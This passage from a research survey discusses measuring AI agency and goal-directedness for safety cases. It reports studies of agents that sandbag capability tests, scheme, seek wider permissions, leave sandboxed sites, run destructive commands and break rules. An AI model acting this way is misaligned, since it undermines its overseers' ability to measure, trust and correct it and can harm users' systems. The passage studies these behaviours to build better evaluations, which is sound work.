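The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is the most useful finding for a cap. The order was also similar when the researchers counted readings or watched whether a model rebuilt a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models in the tower test. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait of the model rather than a quirk of one task. But every task involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. The score also depends on the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash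 to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

A low score is also easy to fake. A model that recognised the test could stay under a cap by stacking blocks badly on purpose. Most capability tests are harder to fool in the dangerous direction, which is scoring too high, because a model can't fake a solution to a problem it can't solve.

The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, which is the larger problem for a passivity-based case. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, that compete with careful measurement. A model with strong goals of its own could therefore get a low score because it neglected the assigned one. The company in the screener example would want a high score, since its screener should use all its skill to judge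 each patch.

### Newer models and assigned goals

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a different measure, which they call blind goal-directedness. It is the tendency to pursue a user's request even when it is unsafe, impossible or inappropriate in context. Their 90 tasks run on a simulated desktop computer. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guess from the file names and run one that deletes everything. In another, the user requests a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, a section of disk that serves as extra memory. Some agents kept trying until they corrupted the disk's partition table and the machine would no longer start.

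A language model judged each run twice, once for whether the agent intended the harmful action and once for whether it completed it. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 93.75% of its decisions on a sample of runs. Across nine models, the agents intended the action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. A lack of skill can hide a model's propensity to act harmfully. Llama 3.2 11B intended the action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, so a developer who counted only completed actions would have rated it the safest of the nine. GPT-5 intended the action in 85.5% of tasks and completed it in 45.5%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 63.3%.

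Shayegani and colleagues designed and refined the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so 80.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The study shows that, on tasks like these, newer models pursue assigned goals too hard more often than not. It gives no information about any goals the models might have of their own.

Evaluators can also ask a model how motivated it is. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models which reported more motivation for a task also tended to do it better and with more effort, as graded by a language model. The correlations were about as large as those in studies of people. Self-reports could supplement the block tests with little extra work, but they are poor evidence for a safety case because a model hiding a goal could misreport its motivation.

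### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from a system's behaviour and tests whether a goal explains it. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming a goal improves those predictions over chance.

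A goal here is a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. To turn U into predictions without assuming that the system is perfect, the method uses the most random behaviour that still achieves a given average utility. For a single decision, that behaviour gives action a the probability

p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliably the system pursues U. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

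MEG = max over β of E[log p(a)] − log(1/n),

where n is the number of actions and the average is over what the system actually does.

Take a mouse that can go left or right and has cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, about 0.69, because it makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese

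2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random would give log(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because avoiding an outcome also counts as a goal under this measure.

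An auditor could use this measure to look for a goal that nobody gave the screener. Suppose the auditor prepares pairs of equally harmful patches, one of which gives the coding agent wider permissions. A screener with no preference should rate the patch with wider permissions as safer about half the time, for a score near 0. If it favoured that patch in 80% of pairs, it would score 0.19 for wider permissions. The screener might only have a mistaken belief about permissions, but the auditor would still have found something the block tests could not detect.

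The method can also search a family of utility functions for the one that fits best, so an auditor only has to choose which outcomes to examine. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind pushes it off course. As they made the agent's behaviour more random, scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal explained its path better.

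They also proved a result that could make long-term goals easier to detect. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the distant outcome. An auditor could therefore look for evidence of a goal for next week in how the system affects tomorrow, but would still have to know which of tomorrow's states to examine.

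The method's main weakness is that the score depends on which outcomes the auditor chooses. If the auditor leaves out the outcome that the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. If the auditor includes the system's own actions, any perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score, since its goal can be described as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. The calculation also requires access to the environment and may be impractical for large systems. The score does not correct for skill either, so a strongly goal-directed but unskilled agent scores low. Everitt and colleagues set out to remove this confusion between goal-directedness and skill.

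The maximum MEG score also grows with the number of decisions. It is 69 for 100 two-way choices, so a cap set as a single MEG value would mean little unless everyone used the same test.

### Empowerment

Some researchers avoid naming goals at all and measure how much a system's actions affect what happens next. This quantity is called empowerment. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define a version for language models as the average of

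log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)].

The ratio compares two forecasts of the outcome, one made with knowledge of the agent's action and one without. If the action makes no difference, as in a sealed room, the forecasts agree and the logarithm of the ratio is 0. An agent that is equally likely to choose either of two doors into different rooms has an empowerment of 1 bit.

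The mouse example shows that empowerment and goal-directedness can differ widely, though they are easy to confuse. Both measures in the table use natural logarithms and cover only the mouse's next position.

| Mouse goes to the cheese | Goal-directedness (MEG) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.69 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes to the cheese has no empowerment by this definition, because anyone who knows where the cheese is can predict the result without seeing the mouse move. The older definition uses the largest value that any way of choosing could produce, which is 0.69 for all three mice, so it depends on the options open to the mouse and not on what the mouse does with them.

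Song and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents many different tasks, so that the agents' choices vary between runs. They present empowerment as a stand-in for general capability. Empowerment rose with the agents' average reward on three of the four kinds of website they tested (rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94). Shopping sites showed no clear relationship, possibly because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

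Empowerment could be more useful for noticing when an agent gains power. In one experiment, agents needed a username and password from a hidden page to use an administrator's panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate is approximate. The method didn't depend on anyone specifying that logging in was important, so it might also flag other gains in access that a developer had not thought to list.

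High scores can have other causes. On a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones invented tools and produced a variety of error messages, which raised their empowerment. On another test, a Qwen model scored high because it left the simulated website for the real internet in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues consider this score inflated because the model was failing its task, but a safety auditor would probably still want to know that the model had left the simulated website.

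For a safety case, then, empowerment mostly reflects a model's capability and affordances. It measures how much the model could do if it had a goal.

### Sliders and legal ceilings

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to limit agency directly. They see this as a way to reduce the risks that motivate Scientist AI while keeping some of the benefits of agents. They divide agency into three dimensions:

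- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, regardless of what the task needs.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, which researchers also study in goal-drift experiments.

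Boddy and Joseph propose measuring each dimension inside the model with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, with the weights chosen so that the total indicates some property. Yida Chen and colleagues had earlier used such probes to find what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social class, and let users adjust those inferences on a dashboard.

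The proposed "agency sliders" would work in a similar way. An operator sets a target between −1 and 1 for a dimension such as persistence. While the model runs, the software changes its activations h to

h + αv,

where v is the direction that a probe associates with persistence and α is the strength of the push. A second probe reads the result, and the software adjusts α until the reading matches the target. An operator could then turn persistence down without retraining the model.

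Boddy and Joseph have not trained the probes or tested the approach, which they say still needs empirical validation. Even if the probes worked in the laboratory, the software would correct the probes' reading, not the model's behaviour. If the second probe responded to how persistent a text sounds, the slider could show −1 while the model behaved as before.

The legal proposals depend on reliable measurements. Regulators would require tests before a high-risk system is released, and set lower caps for sensitive uses. Insurers would charge more for systems with more agency. Above a certain level of agency, the law would forbid further development or deployment, much as it limits emissions or holdings of nuclear material. Such a cap needs a measurement that stays reliable when a company has money at stake, which is a much higher standard than a research result has to meet.

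The three dimensions also fit a passivity-based safety case imperfectly. Independent operation is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, and a model can have a lot of it without having its own goals. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for the sake of reliability. However, persistence is the dimension that would worry someone who might need to stop the system.

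### Are goals in the system or in the description?

All these proposals assume that a model has some amount of agency to measure. Several philosophers and computer scientists disagree, and argue that a goal is part of how an observer describes a system, not a property of the system itself.

An early mathematical version is *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which distinguishes two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description states what the system does in response to each input, and an "agent" description states what it is trying to achieve. The device description is better for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain the stone's curved path. For a thermostat, the two are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

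If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that the best mix of descriptions of that kind gives to the observed behaviour. Suppose an object crosses a grid, and one observer's agent descriptions give its path a probability of 0.004 and the device descriptions 0.001. That observer should be 0.004 / 0.005 = 80% confident that the object is an agent. A second observer knows a simple rule about following walls, which raises the device figure to 0.016, and should be only 0.004 / 0.020 = 20% confident. They saw the same path, and neither made a mistake. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call their definition of agency relative.

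In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to every part of the concept. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to draw a boundary around it, decide which actions originate inside the boundary, and define what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They argue that each choice is partly arbitrary. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. In mathematical work on inferring goals from behaviour, a goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with anything a system does, so researchers need some further principle to rule it out.

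Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They point out that the mouse in the MEG example could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and that its path through the grid may be the same in each case. The same difficulty arises for a language model that appears to be blocking an administrator's access to its weights. They also argue that the calculations break down when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the number of cases grows exponentially.

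They doubt that looking inside a system would help, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. As evidence, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. When there was enough data to judge, the classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the probes that Boddy and Joseph propose. Comparing raw weights is a hard test because separately trained networks can arrange the same computation in many different ways, whereas a probe of one model's activations only has to work for that model.

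*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, so it looks for a kind of information processing that every agent must have. But a safety case may not need agency to be independent of every frame. Speed is also relative to a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures from the road. A safety case could likewise fix the boundary of the system, the outcomes of concern and the test conditions in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they fit.

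The drawback is that the company could say only that its screener showed no sign of steering towards wider permissions, longer operation or the other outcomes on a list, not that the screener has no goals.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a goal explains a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a grid to a marked square. The model could see the whole grid. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open ground to a maze.

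The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open ground to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seemed to be responding to the task and not to particular layouts.

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. Nobody had asked for the key, so this is a small example of behaviour that a safety case based on passivity needs to catch.

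The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, linear probes identified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, reached 75.7%. The neural network usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares, but it reconstructed walls less precisely. The difference between the two probes matters for agency sliders because they depend on linear probes.

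The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best route on the reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the reconstructed one. So the model may often have gone wrong because it had a poor picture of the grid, not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, since a move that is wrong on one map will sometimes be right on another. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did.

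Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had finished reasoning, the best version got the first move right 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first move right only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did afterward, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. The activations seem to contain a rough plan, which becomes more focused on the next step as the model reasons.

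These results answer part of the objection about observers. A description that fits both a model's behaviour and its activations has more support than one that fits only its behaviour. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Replacing activations with ones from a grid where the goal was elsewhere changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link as an open problem.

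Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, have since established such a link for coding tasks. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a list of things to program, such as checking for palindromes, and looked for signs of which item it would do next. They found these signs in 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They could correctly describe the next item from the heads' output about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and more than 90% of the time a few tokens before the new code began. When they copied the signal from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

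This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the signal changed the behaviour, and the same signal worked in a different programming language. However, a slider that suppressed a goal in one part of the model might still let it affect behaviour through other parts. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from reading the instructions, the model could still do most of its tasks. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250 heads.

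The goals in both studies came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads its goal from the instructions as it writes, rather than carrying the goal along. If so, the method might fail to detect a goal that comes from training. However, they also report informative readings about the intentions of a misaligned model, so the method is a promising way to look for goals that a developer did not assign.

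### One number or a profile

Regulators could write a single number for agency into law, companies could compare models with it, and the public could understand it. The best evidence for such a number comes from Everitt and colleagues, who found that models ranked in roughly the same order across several tasks. That consistency supports a single score for how hard a model works at what it is told to do, but not for other aspects of agency.

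Among the three mice, for example, the one that always goes to the cheese ranks as the most agentic by MEG but the least agentic by the empowerment of its actual choices. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference. Multiplying scores for goals, affordances and capability could also hide a risk, even though Bengio and Cohen argue that dangerous agency requires all three. The screener has almost no affordances, so its product would be close to zero even if it had a strong goal, yet the screener could still let a harmful patch through.

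Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a similar complaint about scales of autonomy. A robot may run by itself on a factory floor but fail in a crowded street, so one level cannot describe it. They propose profiles, or "phenotypes", based on whether a system acts on its own beliefs and desires, whether its actions follow rationally from them, and whether an observer can explain those actions. The last criterion is a poor choice for a safety cap, because a system whose actions nobody could explain would count as less agentic even though it would hardly be safer.

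A profile with a separate limit for each entry suits a safety case better, because a low score on one entry can't make up for a high score on another. The entries also need different limits, since the screener should score high on using its ability for the assigned task, low on empowerment, and as close to zero as possible on steering towards outcomes that nobody asked for.

The passivity premise depends on that last entry, which has the least evidence behind it. MacDermott and colleagues tested their search for unknown goals only on a small grid, and the clearest readings of goals inside language models are of goals given in the prompt. For now, a developer could use a profile to show that a model has too much agency, but not to show that its own goals are weak enough to ignore. The profile might also change with the deployment, since Everitt and colleagues tested their models without scaffolds.

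## The view that agency belongs to the whole system

A language model does nothing until other software sends it a prompt, and it affects the world only when software or a person acts on its reply. On one view, a model therefore has no fixed level of agency. The prompt gives it a goal, a loop keeps calling it, tools and permissions let it act, and memory lets it continue earlier work. If this is right, a profile of the bare screener describes only one of many systems that someone could build around the same model.

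### The dispute over tool AI

The view goes back to a 2012 dispute about whether advanced AI needs goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected powerful AI systems to be agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can choose another. Because the program isn't trying to maximise anything, it has no reason to trick the driver.

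Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool and described both tools and agents as working in two steps. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then describes the action and its likely effects to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. So the calculation can be the same in both, and the agency comes from what the software does with the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool's version of the second step, even for a very intelligent system. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) also questioned the habit of picturing such a system as a single rational agent.

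Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that describing a plan to a person is harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search through billions of positions, which nobody could read, so the program has to choose what to tell the user. If its designers score explanations by how well people understand or like them, the program will select its words for their effects on people. It could then learn to manipulate people even if it had no other way to act. LawZero's rule against training on the effects of answers addresses the same danger.

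In an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky accepted that adding a loop would probably turn a tool into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will prefer agents because they are faster and learn better. If a person's approval takes half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. Acting helps a system learn because an agent can choose which data to study or run an experiment. Since an agent can also decline to act when acting wouldn't help, Gwern infers that the best agent will perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back.

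That inference concerns performance and leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can cause. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the change. The essay's forecast of what people would build has held up well, though, since today's leading models routinely work as agents.

Language models also make Karnofsky's distinction between tool and agent less clear. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool might come up with dangerous plans by itself was mostly theoretical. Then GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of an agent. A model like this may be passive in one scaffold and pursue a goal in another, so evaluators need to know how much the scaffold affects its behavior.

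### Measuring sensitivity to scaffolding

To put a number on sensitivity to scaffolding, write A(m, s) for the score of model m on a measure of agency in scaffold s, and s₀ for a baseline scaffold. The sensitivity to s is then

A(m, s) − A(m, s₀).

To find out which part of a scaffold matters, an evaluator can hold the model fixed and change one part at a time. The table gives invented example results for an agent that manages a company's files. The score is the share of 200 runs in which the agent tries to widen its own permissions without being asked.

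| Scaffold (illustrative figures) | Runs with an attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: neutral prompt, one tool, no memory, 10 steps | 2% | – |
| System prompt states a long-term goal | 14% | +12 |
| Five more tools | 3% | +1 |
| Memory of earlier runs | 4% | +2 |
| 200 steps instead of 10 | 5% | +3 |
| Sub-agents available | 2% | 0 |
| Memory and 200 steps together | 19% | +17 |

With 200 runs in each row, a change of 3 points or less could be chance, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether tools, memory, longer runs or sub-agents matter by themselves. But memory and longer runs clearly matter together. Their separate effects add up to 5 points, while their joint effect is 17, perhaps because an agent with more time can build on its notes. Tests that change one element at a time miss such joint effects. Testing every combination of the five elements would take 32 rows and 6,400 runs.

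The agent must also be able to request permissions in every row. A model with no tools can't, so it would score 0% whatever its tendencies. One remedy is to give every version the same dummy command for requesting access and count how often the model uses it.

Longer runs create another difficulty. Suppose each action has an independent 0.5% chance of being an unauthorised step. The chance of at least one such step in n actions is

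1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is about 5% for 10 actions and 39% for 100. The longer run is more dangerous, but the model's tendency at each step is the same. An evaluator who reports the rate per action as well as the rate per run can tell these apart.

Something like this may explain a result in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), where "harness" means scaffold. GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in OpenAI's Codex than in the OpenClaw harness, but it was also less safe in Codex. The paper's explanation is that the model took many more actions in Codex.

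### The same model in different scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models from early 2026 the same 2,617 test items in four ways. The first was a direct question. The second was a loop in which the model could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the third, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent each to a separate call of the model, and combined the replies. The items tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing the wrong requests. Most of these concern what a model tends to do rather than how skilled it is, though none measures agency.

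Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% were safe when the model answered directly, 75.1% in the loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The loop and the critic therefore made almost no difference on average. The loop may have had little effect because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had records. The rest were little different from direct questions.

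On sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the average result across models by only 0.4 percentage points, but its effects on some models were large and in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often with map-reduce than when it answered directly, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could not have predicted the scaffold's effect on the other.

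Part of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the test format. Most items were multiple choice, and the calls that worked on the separate parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras found that scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety items. A scaffold can therefore change a safety score by changing the question, even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

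Comparisons of harnesses for newer agents show a similar pattern. *ShellBench* (2026) tested models on 100 everyday tasks in 53,100 runs. The share of runs that failed a safety criterion ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across 55 combinations of eleven models and their harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in that share, and the choice of harness accounted for 4.7%. The best and worst harnesses were only 3 points apart.

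*ActBench* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro into six harnesses and exposed it to attacks. The model remained vulnerable in at least 73.7% of the malicious runs in every harness, and vulnerability varied less between harnesses than between models.

These results seem to count against the view that the scaffold supplies the agency, but both studies compared one agent harness with another. The change that matters most for a passivity-based safety case is from a bare model to an agent, and the 4.7% figure doesn't include that change. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) did compare bare models with agents built on them. Some harnesses made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others made little difference or made it less likely to.

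Harnesses may also matter more as models improve. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), weaker coding agents often caused harm whichever harness they used. With stronger agents, it was more common for the same task to lead to harm in one harness but not in another. A developer with a strong model therefore has more reason to test the exact harness it plans to use.

### Asking a model what it would do

Describing a situation and asking a model how it would act takes much less work than building a test environment. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests assume a model's answers to descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it runs in a scaffold. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization and give four reasons for doubting it.

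A questionnaire gives a model different inputs from those an agent would receive. In their example, the questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would have to find the news in a cheerful email about the new version, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and gossip about a rival's product, with no sign that a moral choice was coming.

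The outputs differ too. The questionnaire offers a choice between copying and not copying, while an agent acts through many small commands that may each look harmless. The agent also sees the result of each command and can change its approach. The scaffold changes how the model decides, by prompting it to plan and by storing notes that it rereads later.

Some of their evidence concerns capability rather than propensity. For example, one simple scaffold raised a model's success rate at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. They also give more relevant evidence that models comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than in chat, which the Singapore Consensus also reported. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question whether the assumption holds.

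Researchers can test the assumption by giving a model the same problem in both forms. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) did this for the skill of working out what other people believe. In the agentic version, a model had to make a character believe something, such as that an object was in a certain room, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. In the question-and-answer version, the model read a story in which this had already happened, and passed only if it correctly answered every question about who believed what.

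When the target belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing the agentic version were about an eighth of its odds of passing the questions. For a model that passed 80% of the questions, a drop that size would mean passing 33% of the agentic version. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between the two versions. The gap between answering and acting therefore depends on the model, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every model. The test measured skill, so it doesn't show whether tendencies carry over from answers to actions any better.

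Questionnaires can mislead even without a scaffold. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers that nobody wanted, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary answers. The average correlation between the self-reports and the ratings was 0.09, close to zero, though it reached 0.40 for wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports poorly predicted the choices of 25 models, even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire's statements.

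Self-reports do only a little better for agents. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models about 23 aspects of how they handle everyday tasks, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. Their answers only partly matched what they did. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents said they were strongly committed to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because their answers were the same in every run, they couldn't be used to predict which runs would involve a broken rule.

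Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose validating a test on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. If the test often fails to detect the tendency in these models across a range of scaffolds and situations, then not detecting it in another model is little evidence that it is absent. A developer could apply this method to passivity by training some screeners to favour patches that widen an agent's permissions and checking whether its tests identify those screeners.

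The screener is a favourable case for questionnaires because its job is to answer questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for models used only in chat, and a test made of realistic patch descriptions would be close to the screener's real work. The developer would lose that advantage if it turned the screener into an agent.

### A passive model or a hidden disposition

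Suppose a model shows almost no signs of having goals when tested alone, but many when it runs in a scaffold. The model may be passive, and the scaffold may be the agent. If someone connected Google Maps to a car's steering, the car would drive to the chosen address, but nobody would conclude that Google Maps had a goal all along. The model could also have had a disposition to pursue goals that it could act on only in the scaffold, like the jailed robber in Clymer and colleagues' example, who steals nothing until someone opens his cell.

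If the scaffold supplied all the agency, two equally skilled models should behave alike in the same scaffold. *V³AST-Bench* can be used to test this because it pairs its safety tasks with versions that measure only whether the agent can do the work. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of these versions, but the success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. The two models clearly had different dispositions in the same scaffold. But a disposition to follow malicious instructions isn't a goal of the model's own, so this result does not settle whether either model is passive.

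Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *SchemeArena* by varying whether the prompt gives an agent a long-term goal. They measured scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the task. Older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 22% to 32% of runs without the goal and 74% to 81% with it. The increase fits the first reading, since the models were following a goal from the prompt. The scheming without an assigned goal fits the second, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that the models inferred useful strategies from their role, task and tools.

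The lower figures need caution. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed, so neither set of rates estimates how often models scheme in ordinary use. They also used a language model to judge the runs. On a sample that people had labelled, the judge missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, which is possible only if it correctly cleared no innocent runs. It may therefore have counted some innocent runs as scheming, which would inflate the rates measured without a goal.

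An evaluator could distinguish between the two readings by giving one copy of an agent the long-term goal of gaining permissions and another the goal of giving up any it didn't need. If the model is passive, each copy should pursue the goal it was given. If the second copy still tried to gain permissions, and confusion could not explain it, that would be evidence that the tendency came from the model.

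Researchers can also look inside the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) notes that even in people, it is unclear whether stated appetite for risk and actual risk-taking reflect one disposition or two. In a language model, researchers can find the internal directions that influence self-reports and those that influence behavior, and change them separately. Similar work on goals could test whether a bare model and the agent built on it share a disposition.

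The two readings have different consequences for a safety case about the bare model. On the first reading, it may be true that the screener has no goals, but this gives no protection once someone puts the screener in a loop with a goal. The safety case then depends heavily on the premise that the screener has no tools or memory. It also needs the premise that nobody gives the screener standing instructions to achieve anything. LawZero's design relies on a similar separation between predictor and scaffold.

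On the second reading, the claim about goals is false, and tests of the bare model failed to show this. The disposition might appear in the screener even without a scaffold. The coding agent writes the descriptions that the screener reads, and a description could include a role or goal that brings out the disposition, as a scaffold might. Tests of the screener should therefore include descriptions written to do this.

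Either way, the developer has to state in the safety case which configuration the evidence covers, and test again when that configuration changes.

### Evidence from code and everyday use

If agency belongs to the system, some of the evidence has to come from outside the model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply hazard analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a company that uses AI coding agents. They argue that some hazards, such as monitoring that responds too slowly, are properties of the deployment that assessments focused on the model don't reveal.

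In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count an agent's memories, permissions, login details, unfinished tasks and rules about when to act as parts of the system. An agent that keeps such records can be unsafe even when the current prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, so designers can't judge its safety one task at a time, as they usually do. An outdated summary can override new evidence, and a saved login can give access long after the user meant it to end. An evaluator who starts every test with an empty memory would miss both problems.

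Reading the scaffold's code is an easy way to measure how much autonomy a system has. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of design, so the code should show much of it. A reviewer can look up the maximum number of steps, the list of tools and the commands that need a person's approval. Suppose two versions of the coding agent run the same model for up to 50 steps, but one asks for approval before every command and the other only before deleting files. The second has more autonomy, and the reviewer can establish this without running either.

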